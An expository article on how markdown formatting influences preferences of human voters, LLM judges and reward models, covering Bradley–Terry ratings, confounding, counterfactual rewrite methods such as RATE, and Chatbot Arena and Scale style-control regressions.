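# How markdown headers, bullet lists and bold text affect which AI answers people and models prefer

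## Markdown formatting and how preferences between answers are recorded

Markdown is a notation for marking headings, lists and emphasis in plain text with characters such as `#` and `**`. AI chat assistants use it in many answers. When people or other AI systems compare two answers to the same question, they tend to prefer the one with more markdown. Developers use such comparisons to rank and train models, so a preference for formatting can influence both which model ranks highest and how later models write. Showing that formatted answers win is much easier than showing how much of their advantage comes from the formatting.

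Suppose someone asks how to sleep better. One answer runs as plain prose:

> Go to bed at the same time every night, have no caffeine after lunch, and keep the bedroom dark and quiet.

Another has a header, bullets and bold text:

```
### Sleeping better

- Go to bed at the **same time** every night.
- Have **no caffeine** after lunch.
- Keep the bedroom **dark and quiet**.
```

A chat window would show the first line of the second answer in large type, turn the hyphens into bullets and put the words between asterisks in bold. Apart from the header, the two answers give the same advice in nearly the same words. A reader might prefer the second because its three instructions are faster to find, or might take the layout as a sign of care and never compare the advice.

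Outside a constructed example, the formatted answer may also contain more information. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training models with preferences, gives two answers to a similar question about sleep. The plain one, which Lambert attributes to an early language model, is a single sentence with three tips. The formatted one has headings, a numbered list and bullets, and more than twice as many tips. We couldn't tell from a vote for the formatted answer whether the voter liked the layout or the extra advice.

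### What a person sees and what a model receives

John Gruber developed markdown in 2004 with Aaron Swartz, according to CommonMark, a project that maintains a precise specification of the notation. Gruber's page *Markdown* (Daring Fireball, 2004) describes a syntax and a program that converts text written in it to HTML, the language of web pages. Gruber wanted the unconverted text to be readable too, and his main inspiration was plain-text email.

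A markdown element is a feature written in markdown syntax, such as a header, a list item or a bold span. Researchers usually count elements by searching for the characters that mark them. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), a study of votes on a French comparison site, counts a line as a header if it begins with one to six hash marks and a space. It counts text between two pairs of asterisks as bold, and a line that starts with a hyphen, an asterisk, a plus sign or a number with a full stop as a list item. It also counts code blocks and emoji, although emoji are ordinary characters, not markdown. These counts are easy to produce and reproduce, but they don't measure whether an element is useful, so a header over a single sentence counts the same as one that divides a long answer.

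People mostly see the converted version of markdown. In *MDEval* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for how well models use markdown, human raters saw the formatted page and could press a button to switch to the raw source. A language model normally receives only the source, asterisks included, and must have learned from other text what the asterisks mean. *SteerRM* (2026) offers some evidence that models do learn this. It used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, and found a feature that becomes active on the `**` markers in passages as unrelated as a staff introduction and a house advertisement.

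Rendering matters when a study compares human and machine preferences, because people who read rendered markdown see white space and bold type, while models receive only the characters. Soumik (2026), for example, made such a comparison in *Judging the Judges*, which gave markdown and prose versions of the same content to five language models and had two human annotators judge 30 of the same pairs.

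### Human voters, judges and reward models

An evaluator is the person or model that chooses between the answers. The best-known human evaluators are visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website described in *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models side by side, and votes before the site reveals the models' names. Chiang and colleagues chose paired comparison because they could not expect a large and changing crowd to apply one grading scale consistently.

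Voters on the site can choose "A is better", "B is better", "tie" or "both are bad". In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) model a voter who perceives the two answers as having qualities $q_a$ and $q_b$, and who presses "both are bad" when neither reaches $r$, the voter's threshold for an acceptable answer. Otherwise, the voter picks the answer with the higher perceived quality. They tested this on about 1.26 million votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models that did not change. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Among votes that named a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024, when most of the votes were cast.

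Studies of formatting mostly rely on votes for one answer over the other, which are more consistent than the other votes on record. Zilinskas and colleagues, for instance, drop ties. However, such studies cannot detect any effect of formatting on whether voters find either answer acceptable.

A judge is a language model prompted to do the voter's job. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes three versions of the method. The judge can name the better of two answers or declare a tie, score a single answer, or grade an answer against a reference solution. It can also explain its verdict, which Arena voters don't have to do. In the paper's tests, GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another. High agreement doesn't rule out a bias towards formatting, since a shared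 preference for bullet points would itself make a judge and a voter agree more often.

The wording of the judge prompt may matter. An early and influential one, which Lambert reprints, lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as things to consider. It includes instructions to disregard the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants, but none about layout.

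A reward model is a language model with a small extra layer at the end. It takes in a prompt and one answer and outputs only a number. That number has no unit and means little alone, but the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt is informative.

### Turning choices into strengths and probabilities

The usual tool for all these comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each competitor a strength $s$ and derives the chance of a win from the difference in strengths:

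$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

If A's strength exceeds B's by 0.5, A wins with probability $1/(1+e^{-0.5})$, or about 62%. Equal strengths give 50%. The probability depends only on the difference in strength, so adding the same amount to every strength changes nothing. To rank models, analysts find the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable.

Leaderboards convert these strengths to a more familiar scale. On the scale that Zilinskas and colleagues use, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so the gap of 0.5 above is about 87 points.

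Odds are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. A model that wins 62% of the time has odds of roughly 1.65 to 1. To get back from odds $o$ to a probability, compute $o/(1+o)$. The conversion is needed because regressions on votes report the association of a formatting feature as a percentage change in odds, which looks larger than the matching change in wins. If two answers are evenly matched, the odds are 1. An increase of 20% makes them 1.2, and the win probability becomes $1.2/2.2$, or 54.5%. The gain is 4.5 percentage points, and it shrinks further when one answer is already the clear favourite:

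| Increase in win odds | Win probability, starting from 50% | Win probability, starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51.2% | 80.8% |
| 10% | 52.4% | 81.5% |
| 20% | 54.5% | 82.8% |
| 50% | 60.0% | 85.7% |
| 100% | 66.7% | 88.9% |

A model's Bradley–Terry strength reflects everything that wins it votes. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang imagine one model that gives correct, unbiased answers but writes tersely, and another that is less correct but writes long answers in attractive markdown. Both could end up with the same strength.

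### How preferences become training

Developers also use preference data to train models. In the standard recipe that Lambert describes, they first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons between answers and fit a reward model to them, so that the answers people chose score higher than those they rejected. This step also uses the Bradley–Terry formula, with the scores of two answers in place of the strengths of two models. Finally, the model under training, called the policy, writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The comparisons record which answer won but not why, so the reward model can learn to score bold text highly whether voters favoured the bold text itself or thorough answers that happened to contain it. The policy can then learn to produce bold text.

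Lambert compares how two versions of a model from Tülu 3, a family of openly released models, answer a prompt asking what reinforcement learning from human feedback is. The version without preference training answers in four paragraphs of prose. The version with it uses numbered lists with bold labels and adds separate sections on applications and challenges. The developers trained the model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Lambert finds that the two answers contain similar information, but the second is longer and more structured. One prompt can't show how common this change is, but in this example a single stage of training increased both formatting and length.

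### Association, causation and value

Discussions of formatting conflate three claims that need different evidence. The first is that formatted answers win more often. The second is that formatting itself makes answers win more often, so the same content would win less often without it. The third is that formatting makes an answer better for the reader.

Formatted answers can win more often even when formatting has no effect on votes. Suppose a strong model wins 70% of its contests against a weak one, and voters ignore formatting. The strong model formats 80% of its answers and the weak model formats 20%. Out of 1,000 contests, about 640 will pit a formatted answer from the strong model against a plain one from the weak model, and about 40 will pit a formatted answer from the weak model against a plain one from the strong model. In the other 320, both answers are formatted or both are plain.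 The formatted answer wins 448 of the 640 and 12 of the 40, for a total of 460 out of 680, or 68%. Someone who looked only at the vote count would conclude that formatting more than doubles the odds of winning, even though removing it would not have changed any votes.

Model quality is a confounder in this example because it influences both the amount of formatting and the chance of winning. Confounding can also hide or reverse an effect. If the weak model were the one that used heavy formatting, the same indifferent voters would choose the formatted answer only 32% of the time.

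An analyst who knows which model wrote each answer can remove this error by estimating the models' strengths and the association with formatting in one regression. Length can still distort the estimate, because a single model writes longer answers to some prompts than to others, and longer answers have more room for headers and lists. If voters want the extra tips about sleep, formatted answers from that model will win more often even if nobody cares about the bullets. Style control adds length to the regression as well. Li and colleagues, who introduced it on the Arena, still call their analysis observational, because something they did not measure, such as a step-by-step explanation in answer to a reasoning question, could raise both length and quality.

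The more direct approach is to change an answer's formatting, keep its content the same and see whether the preference changes. The change in preference is the formatting effect. A removal test measures it by deleting markdown elements from an existing answer.

Measuring a formatting effect well doesn't settle the third claim. A voter may choose the bulleted answer because the bullets helped or because it looked more careful at a glance, and the vote is recorded the same way in both cases. Lambert makes a similar point about length, which can make answers feel more thorough or trustworthy to people who evaluate them quickly. The gap between preferring an answer and being helped by it is wider for judge models and reward models, because they don't use the answers themselves and their preferences are at most predictions of what would help a reader.

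People's preference for an answer is easily mistaken for evidence that it is more useful to them, as the *MDEval* benchmark shows. *MDEval* argues that well-structured markdown reduces the reader's mental effort. Its score measures how closely an answer's structure matches that of a rewrite by a strong model, and the score is checked against people's preferences between answers. Neither the score nor the preferences measure what people understood. To show that formatting helps readers, a study would have to give people the same content with and without it, then test what they found, remembered or managed to do.

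## How experiments change the formatting and keep the content

To measure a formatting effect, an experimenter needs a counterfactual pair: two versions of one answer that differ in formatting and nothing else. Call the formatted version $y^F$ and the plain version $y^P$. If a reward model scores them $R(x, y^F)$ and $R(x, y^P)$ for a prompt $x$, the average formatting effect is

$$\tau = \mathbb{E}\left[R(x, y^F) - R(x, y^P)\right]$$

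where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all the prompts and answers of interest. When a judge or a human voter chooses between the versions, the experimenter can count a win for the formatted version as +1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0. If the formatted version wins 50 contests out of 100, loses 30 and ties 20, the effect is +0.2.

The formula assumes two versions of an answer that differ only in formatting, but every way of making one version from the other also changes something else.

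### Deleting markers by rule

A program can strip markdown with a list of search-and-replace rules. This takes little computing, gives the same result every time and never rewords a sentence. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) describes the rules it uses to compare the lengths of answers without counting markup. Its program replaces images with their descriptions, then replaces links with their text, then removes the markers around code, and then those around bold text. It handles images before links because an image in markdown is a link with an exclamation mark in front, and the reverse order would leave stray exclamation marks. The program leaves single asterisks alone because they may be multiplication signs or, in Chinese text, footnote markers.

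Those rules are safe for counting characters but can damage an answer that an evaluator will read. A rule that treats double underscores as bold markers would break Python names such as `__init__`. Deleting the numbers from a numbered list removes the label that an instruction like "go back to step 3" refers to.

Here is the formatted sleep advice from earlier after a program has deleted its markers:

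```
Sleeping better

Go to bed at the same time every night.
Have no caffeine after lunch.
Keep the bedroom dark and quiet.
```

Deleting the hyphens, asterisks and hash marks leaves the line breaks in place, so a model judge still receives something very like a list. The comparison measures the effect of those symbols, since most of the layout survives in both versions. A human voter might see a block of prose, because standard markdown displays join lines separated by a single break into one paragraph.

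Turning a list into prose takes extra words. "To sleep better, go to bed at the same time every night, have no caffeine after lunch, and keep the bedroom dark and quiet" adds only "to" and "and", which seems harmless. But if one bullet reads "The engine overheated" and the next reads "The coolant was low", joining them with "because" adds a claim about the cause that wasn't in the list.

A language model told to delete only the markdown markers can also delete words. To build its training pairs, *SteerRM* had a language model write a markdown answer and then strip the syntax, with instructions not to paraphrase, add or delete anything else. A program checked that no markers remained in the plain versions, and the researchers read 50 random pairs and found the information intact. Yet in the sample pair they print, about planning a birthday party, the words of the heading "Planning Tips" are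 missing from the plain version. The loss is trivial here, but a search for leftover markers could not have caught it, whereas a word-by-word comparison of the two versions would have.

### Adding formatting to plain text

Adding markdown takes more judgement than deleting it. A program could put a hyphen before every sentence and bold the first three words, but hardly anyone writes like that, and an evaluator might reject the result as clumsy. Sensible formatting involves decisions about content, because a new header adds words and bold type marks which words matter most. In the sleep advice, bolding "no caffeine" gives a different emphasis from bolding "after lunch".

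Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) left these decisions to GPT-4o in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, a study of five biases in reward models and judges. Their prompt asked for a more structured answer with nothing else changed. To illustrate the edit, they use a sentence that says the benefits of exercise "include better heart health, stronger bones, and improved mood". The structured version says the benefits "are" better heart health, stronger bones and mood elevation, and numbers each one. Changing "include" to "are" suggests that the list is complete, whereas the original left room for other benefits. The numbered items also stay within one running sentence, so "structure" here is broader than markdown lists, and its effect may differ from that of bullets on separate lines.

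### Asking a language model to rewrite

A language model can also turn lists into fluent prose, adding the connecting words that a deletion rule can't, but the experimenter then no longer knows exactly what changed. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), which uses rewritten answers to train reward models, calls ideal counterfactual texts intractable and treats its own rewrites as approximations.

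Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, a test of reward models, show how rough the approximation can be. They asked GPT-4o to remove the markdown from detailed answers without altering the content. The table gives the average length of the correct answers in tokens, the words and word fragments that models process:

| Type of prompt | With markdown | After removal | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
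| Chat | 423 | 351 | −17% |
| Safety | 385 | 172 | −55% |
| Math | 720 | 500 | −31% |
| Code | 664 | 628 | −5% |

Removing markdown markers always shortens an answer somewhat, because the markers are tokens. But markers alone are unlikely to make up more than half of an answer about safety. An evaluator that prefers the markdown versions may be responding to their length or to material that the rewriter dropped.

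Asking a model for a new answer in prose is even easier, but two separately written answers can differ in content and wording as well as formatting. The request also doesn't remove every habit that accompanies markdown. When *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) told twelve models to write prose, headings, bullets and bold text almost disappeared, but GPT-4.1 still used 9.10 em dashes per 1,000 words, down from 10.62.

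### Rewriting twice so that side effects cancel

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, offer a correction for imperfect rewrites. (The name stands for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators.) Their method compares a rewrite with a rewrite of that rewrite. Applied to a formatted answer, it goes like this:

1. A language model rewrites the answer as plain prose, under instructions to change nothing else.
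2. The same model rewrites the plain version with formatting, under the same restriction.
3. The reward model scores both rewrites, and the experimenter subtracts the plain score from the formatted one.

The original's score drops out. If the original is plain, the model first adds formatting and then removes it. Writing $P(\cdot)$ for a rewrite into plain prose and $F(\cdot)$ for a rewrite with formatting, the difference for one answer $y$ is

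$$\delta = \begin{cases} R(x, F(P(y))) - R(x, P(y)) & \text{if } y \text{ was formatted} \\ R(x, F(y)) - R(x, P(F(y))) & \text{if } y \text{ was plain} \end{cases}$$

and the RATE estimate is the average of $\delta$ over many answers.

To see what the second rewrite does, suppose a formatted answer contains several typos and the rewriter corrects them without being asked.

| Version | Formatted? | Typos? | Score |
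|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | 1.0 |
| Plain rewrite | No | No | 1.1 |
| Plain version rewritten with formatting | Yes | No | 1.3 |

The naive comparison is between the original and its plain rewrite. It gives $1.0 - 1.1 = -0.1$, as though the reward model disliked formatting. RATE gives $1.3 - 1.1 = +0.2$. The original and the last version are both formatted, so the gap of 0.3 between them comes from the corrected typos. If the rewriter had left the typos in, the plain version would have scored 0.8, and the original would have beaten it by 0.2. The naive comparison mixes a loss of 0.2 from the missing formatting with a gain of 0.3 from the corrections. (Reber and colleagues call this the single-rewrite estimate. They keep "naive" for a cruder method, which compares the average score of all answers that have a feature with the average of all those that lack it.)

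Something similar happens in one of their real examples, which tested the effect of length. A short answer about solid-state drives listed all its points on one line. The rewriter made the answer longer, but it also corrected "ssd's" to "SSDs" and put each point on its own line. When it shortened the answer again, it kept the new layout. The original scored 0.134, the longer version 0.174 and the shortened version 0.163. Comparing the original with the longer version gives an estimated effect of length of 0.040, while comparing the two rewrites gives 0.010.

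### When the cancellation works

Reber and colleagues prove that, under two assumptions, their estimate is right on average and converges on the true effect as the number of answers grows. The first is that the rewriter's side effects follow the same pattern whether it adds the feature or removes it. The second is that the reward for a side effect adds to the reward for the feature, so that correcting a typo is worth the same in a list as in prose. Errors cancel only on average, so the result for a single answer can still be well off. The method may also work without these assumptions.

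The researchers tested RATE on a case where the true effect should be about zero: whether a film review begins with a vowel. They inserted typos only into reviews that began with a vowel, then measured how much the opening vowel affected a reward model's scores. One review with typos scored −7.6. It scored −5.6 when rewritten to begin with a consonant, and the same when rewritten again to begin with a vowel. Comparing the original with the first rewrite therefore suggests that the opening vowel lowers the score by 2.0 points, while RATE compares the two rewrites and finds no effect. Across the whole set, the single-rewrite and naive estimates moved further from zero as the researchers added more typos, while the RATE estimate stayed close to it.

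In another test, the researchers replaced the reward model with a classifier that labels text as positive or negative, whose output should not depend on length. They resampled film reviews so that long reviews were increasingly likely to be positive. As this artificial correlation strengthened, the naive estimate came to show a large effect of length. The estimate from a single rewrite stayed near zero but drifted downwards, and the RATE estimate hardly changed. The RATE estimate also stayed nearly constant in a third test, which measured the effect of helpfulness while the researchers varied how often helpful answers were also complex.

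On leading reward models, the naive method reported much larger effects of length than RATE did. The RATE paper concludes that "length bias" may be mostly an artefact of confounding in naive evaluations. This can mislead developers about whether a fix has worked. One of the reward models tested was designed to correct several biases of another, including length bias, and RATE's estimate of the improvement was smaller than the naive estimate.

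These results support RATE as a general method, but formatting is a harder case than typos. GPT-4o corrects typos whichever way it is rewriting, so the assumption about direction holds almost automatically. But turning a list into prose adds connecting words, while turning prose into a list tends to remove them. GPT-4o may also fold a header into a sentence in one direction and have to invent a header in the other. If the second rewrite in the invented example had also added a useful phrase that raised the score by 0.1, the true formatting effect would be 0.1, but RATE's estimate would still be 0.2. Additivity could also fail, for instance if extra length lowered a reward model's score more in a dense paragraph than in a list.

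Researchers can look for such problems by grading additions and removals separately, as *RewardExplainer* (2026) does. It uses two language models to score each rewrite from 1 to 10 on how well it makes the intended edit and preserves the rest. Researchers can also repeat the typo test with formatting, by adding typos only to the formatted answers and checking that the estimate doesn't change.

Bharadwaj and colleagues used the double rewrite to study how list structure affects the preferences of reward models, judges and people. In their appendix, the prompt for removing the list structure again is identical to the prompt for removing flattery. This is probably a copying error, but it leaves unclear how they produced the plain versions.

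### Why removing and adding can give different effects

An evaluator receives two finished versions of an answer, so the gap between their scores is the same whether the experiment added formatting to one or removed it from the other. Experiments that add formatting can still get different results from experiments that remove it, because they start from different answers and produce different texts.

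Answers that a model chose to format are often ones that suit it, such as a recipe with nine steps. Taking the layout away from a recipe may do more harm than adding layout to a two-sentence reply does good. Statisticians call the average effect among answers that already have a feature the effect on the treated, and the average among those that lack it the effect on the untreated. If a share $p$ of all answers is formatted, the overall effect is

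$$\tau = p\,\tau_{\text{formatted}} + (1-p)\,\tau_{\text{plain}}$$

Suppose formatting has an effect of 0.3 on answers that had it and 0.1 on answers that didn't. The overall effect is 0.22 if 60% of answers were formatted and 0.28 if 90% were, even with the same evaluator.

Reber and colleagues see no reason to expect the two effects to match, and add that human preferences are often asymmetric. The comparison to human preferences seems weaker here, since a voter who sees two finished answers doesn't know which is the original, and so can't experience the plain one as a loss.

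The editing can also affect which version is preferred. Deleting markdown markers tends to leave fragments that nobody would have written as prose, which makes the plain version look worse than it needs to. Adding headers also adds words, which can improve the answer themselves. Both effects make formatting seem more beneficial than it is, though not necessarily by the same amount.

### Choices that change the result

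Judges and people may favour an answer because of its position. If the formatted version always comes first, a judge that picks the first answer 60% of the time regardless of its contents will appear to prefer formatting. Showing every pair in both orders and averaging the results removes this error. Soumik's markdown-versus-prose pairs had always put markdown first, so Soumik added copies with the order reversed.

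The measured preference for formatting depends on how a study counts ties. Suppose a judge prefers the formatted version in 30 pairs, the plain version in 10, and calls the other 60 equal. Leaving out the ties gives formatting a 75% win rate, while counting each as half a win gives 60%. Forcing a choice could give anything from 30% to 90%, depending on how the judge settles the pairs it finds equal. A reward model rarely produces an exact tie, so Bharadwaj and colleagues count how often it scores the structured version higher. That share doesn't measure the size of the gap. A reward model that added 0.01 points for every list would favour lists in 100% of matched pairs, but such a small bonus would seldom outweigh a real difference in content.

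When a judge shows no formatting preference, that result needs checking too. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that a judge which never changes its verdict would pass every test of indifference to formatting, so they also test whether judges respond when an edit changes the substance of a claim.

People's choices can also depend on how the answers are displayed and what instructions they get beforehand. Deleting asterisks removes bold type if the markdown is rendered but removes clutter if it is shown as raw text, so the same edit could lower a voter's opinion of an answer in the first case and raise it in the second. Bharadwaj and colleagues asked participants to "pay close attention to the content and formatting of the responses", which may have made them notice lists more than an ordinary user would.

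An experimenter must also decide whether to delete formatting elements one at a time or all together. Suppose an answer scores 1.0 with a header and bullets, 0.95 without the header, 0.9 without the bullets and 0.6 without either. Deleting only the header lowers the score by 0.05 and deleting only the bullets lowers it by 0.1, but deleting both lowers it by 0.4, because either element alone was enough to make the answer look organised. An experimenter who added up the single deletions would badly underestimate the total effect of formatting. If two elements only work together, the same sum can overestimate the total, because each deletion removes the whole effect and the sum counts it twice.

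Finally, the tested answers may not be typical. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested lists with 100 one-sentence English questions, and they caution that synthetic edits may not cover the variety of natural writing. Their participants' preferences also tracked list structure more closely in the edited pairs than human choices did in ordinary training data. They suggest that a feature stands out more when everything else stays the same. If so, a controlled experiment could find a larger effect than formatting has when two answers differ in many ways.

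### A checklist for counterfactual pairs

The size of an edit is a poor guide to whether the content survived. As Chen and colleagues note, changing two words can alter how much a claim covers, while a rewritten paragraph can preserve its meaning. In their own study of scientific claims, people decided which edits changed the correct verdict, and the models that wrote, checked and judged the edits came from three separate families. Adapted to formatting, and combined with the problems above, this suggests the following checks:

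- A person who reads both versions finds the same claims in each, with the same conditions and hedges.
- A word-by-word comparison shows no missing header text and no connecting words that add a claim.
- The two versions have about the same length once the markers are gone.
- Typos and factual errors appear in both versions or in neither.
- Both versions come from the same writer. Either a program has changed only the markers, or one model has rewritten both.
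- The elements under test are present in one version and absent from the other in the form that the evaluator receives, line breaks included.
- Each version could pass for an answer that someone would actually write.

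## Markdown counts in Chatbot Arena votes

Chatbot Arena has collected more than a million votes, in which people compare answers from different models. Those answers differ in content, length and formatting all at once. Chiang and colleagues designed the site to pair anonymous models at random, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the names appear don't count towards the rankings. These precautions stop voters from rewarding a famous name, but they don't randomise formatting, because each model tends to format its answers in its own way.

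Style control is a statistical substitute for the missing counterfactual pairs. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang introduced it in August 2024 on the blog of the research group that then ran the site, in LMSYS's *Does style matter?*. (The platform later became LMArena and now goes by the name Arena.)

### Adding style to the ratings

The ordinary ratings come from a logistic regression. For vote $i$, the variable $x_{i,m}$ is 1 if model $m$ wrote the left-hand answer, −1 if it wrote the right-hand one and 0 if it took no part. The outcome $y_i$ is 1 if the left-hand answer won and 0 if it lost. With a strength $\beta_m$ for each model, the Bradley–Terry probability of a win on the left is

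$$P(y_i = 1) = \sigma\left(\sum_m x_{i,m}\,\beta_m\right) = \sigma(\beta_A - \beta_B), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

where A is the model on the left and B the model on the right. The regression finds the strengths that minimise the average of a penalty, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to whatever actually happened. If the formula gave A a 70% chance and A won, the penalty is 0.36. If A lost, it is 1.20.

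Style control adds a term for each style feature:

$$P(y_i = 1) = \sigma\left(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k\, z_{i,k}\right)$$

Here $z_{i,k}$ measures how much more of feature $k$ A's answer has than B's, and $\gamma_k$ is the coefficient for that feature. LMSYS compares this to treating the length difference as another competitor with its own Arena score. The regression estimates the models' strengths and the style coefficients together, so the coefficients depend largely on how results vary when the same models are compared with different gaps in length or markdown.

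The first version used four features: the number of tokens, headers, bold elements and lists. For each one, LMSYS divides the difference between the two answers by their total:

$$d = \frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}$$

A 20-token gap matters much less between long answers than between short ones. The formula gives 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens and 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40. LMSYS then puts the features on a common scale. It labels this step only "normalize", which usually means subtracting the average of $d$ over all votes and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely $d$ varies. If so, $\gamma_k$ is the change in the log-odds of winning for a lead of one standard deviation.

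The idea had a precursor in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, in which Dubois and colleagues used regression to correct automatic evaluators for answer length. Their length term, as LMSYS reports it, is

$$\tanh\left(\frac{f_A - f_B}{\mathrm{sd}(f_A - f_B)}\right)$$

The tanh function flattens near −1 and 1, so widening an already very large length gap changes the term little. But the term depends only on the raw difference, so a 20-token gap gets the same value whether the answers are short or long.

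### One contest worked through

Suppose A's answer has 600 tokens and B's has 400, with the markdown counts below. This example uses invented standard deviations and sets the averages to zero, but its coefficients are the ones LMSYS reported in August 2024.

| Feature | A | B | $d$ | Standard deviation | $z$ | Coefficient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 600 | 400 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.249 | 0.199 |
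| Lists | 12 | 8 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| Headers | 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| Bold | 6 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.019 | 0.019 |

The contributions add up to about 0.258. If the two models are equally strong, A's chance of winning is $\sigma(0.258)$, or 56.4%. With only the three markdown terms, it would be 51.5%, even though A has three times as many headers and bold spans as B.

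The calculation also shows how style control changes a rating. During fitting, each result pulls a model's strength up or down in proportion to the gap between the outcome and the predicted probability. Without style terms, a win for A in an even match pulls its strength up by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. With them, the pull is only 1 − 0.564 = 0.436, because the formula already gave A a 56.4% chance of winning. A loss pulls A down by 0.564 instead of 0.5. A model that regularly writes longer and more formatted answers than its opponents must therefore win more often to get the same rating.

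### The August 2024 results

LMSYS ran the regression with length alone, with markdown alone and with both:

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Both | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |

Adding length to the regression reduced the coefficient for lists by 72%, the one for bold by 66% and the one for headers by 45%. Adding markdown reduced the length coefficient by only 7%. Much of the apparent advantage of formatted answers therefore came from their length. In an even match, an answer that leads by one standard deviation on all three markdown features has a predicted win probability of 55.3% if the regression omits length and 51.8% if length is included. A lead of one standard deviation in length gives 56.2%. LMSYS concluded that length was the dominant style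 factor and that the markdown effects were "second order".

The rankings nevertheless moved a good deal when LMSYS controlled for markdown:

| Model | Original rank | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (May 2024) | 10 | 8 | 13 | 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

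Controlling for markdown alone lifted Claude 3 Opus by eight places, while controlling for length alone lifted it by two. Markdown can shift rankings this much even though its coefficients are small, partly because markdown counts stand in for length when length isn't controlled for. Also, each coefficient describes the effect in a single contest, and a model's rating reflects its habits over all its contests. On the usual leaderboard scale, a model that always trailed its opponents by one standard deviation on all three markdown features would gain about 13 points from the full set of controls. That can move a model several places when ratings are close, and five models shared sixth place before the adjustment.

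On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first, and Claude 3 Opus from fourteenth to seventh. GPT-4o-mini fell from fourth to eleventh, and Grok-2-mini from fifth to thirteenth. In LMSYS's figures, Llama 3.1 405B stayed sixth overall and moved only from fourth to third on hard prompts, although LMSYS described it as rising substantially.

These changes show that style and rating were related, but not which ranking is fairer. If Grok-2-mini's longer answers contained more of what people needed, the adjustment lowered its rating too much.

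### Tone and emoji

In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended the regression to emoji and emotional tone. They counted the emoji and had a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, classify the tone of each model's side of a conversation into one of five categories, from very negative to very positive. They told Gemini to ignore the user's messages and the mood of the subject matter.

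| Feature | Coefficient | Win probability in an even match, one standard deviation ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.2381 | 55.9% |
| Headers | 0.0290 | 50.7% |
| Lists | 0.0201 | 50.5% |
| Bold | 0.0135 | 50.3% |
| Emoji | −0.0039 | 49.9% |

The length coefficient is about eight times the header coefficient, close to the August 2024 result. Headers and lists have swapped ranks, but without margins of error, the 0.009 gap between them is little evidence of a real difference. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers April to July 2025, also found the style coefficients fairly stable over time.

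Tone had coefficients about as large as those for markdown, ranging from −0.0428 for a negative tone to 0.0285 for a very positive one. When Chen and colleagues left out length and formatting, the very positive coefficient rose to 0.0419, so very positive answers were probably also longer or more formatted. With all the controls included, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose.

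A prompt can affect both the style of an answer and how people vote on it. In the raw results of the same analysis, very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that some users had asked for abuse, with prompts such as "Roast me", so the result may not hold for other kinds of prompts. Formatting has the same problem, because a request for a step-by-step plan makes a list more likely and also makes voters more likely to want one.

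### Scale's leaderboard

Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, runs a rival ranking, described in its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025). Users chat with a model they choose and are occasionally invited to compare its next answer with another model's, with both names hidden. They can decline before seeing either answer. Participants are mostly casual users, and about 60% had voted in three comparisons or fewer.

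Scale's regression includes the differences in tokens and loading time, a single count of markdown elements, and a term for whether a model was already part of the conversation. The markdown count comes from a program that parses the markdown as a display would, so it omits stray asterisks. It adds all the elements together, so one more header has the same weight as one more bold word.

Scale AI found that users preferred longer answers, richer formatting and longer loading times. Before any adjustment, an answer on the left won 20% of contests when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other, and 67% when it was 2,000 tokens longer. The report gives no coefficient for markdown, only the direction of the association and the changes in rank that follow from controlling for it:

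| Model | Original rank | Markdown only | Length only | All three controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| o3 | 9 | 5 | 10 | 9 |
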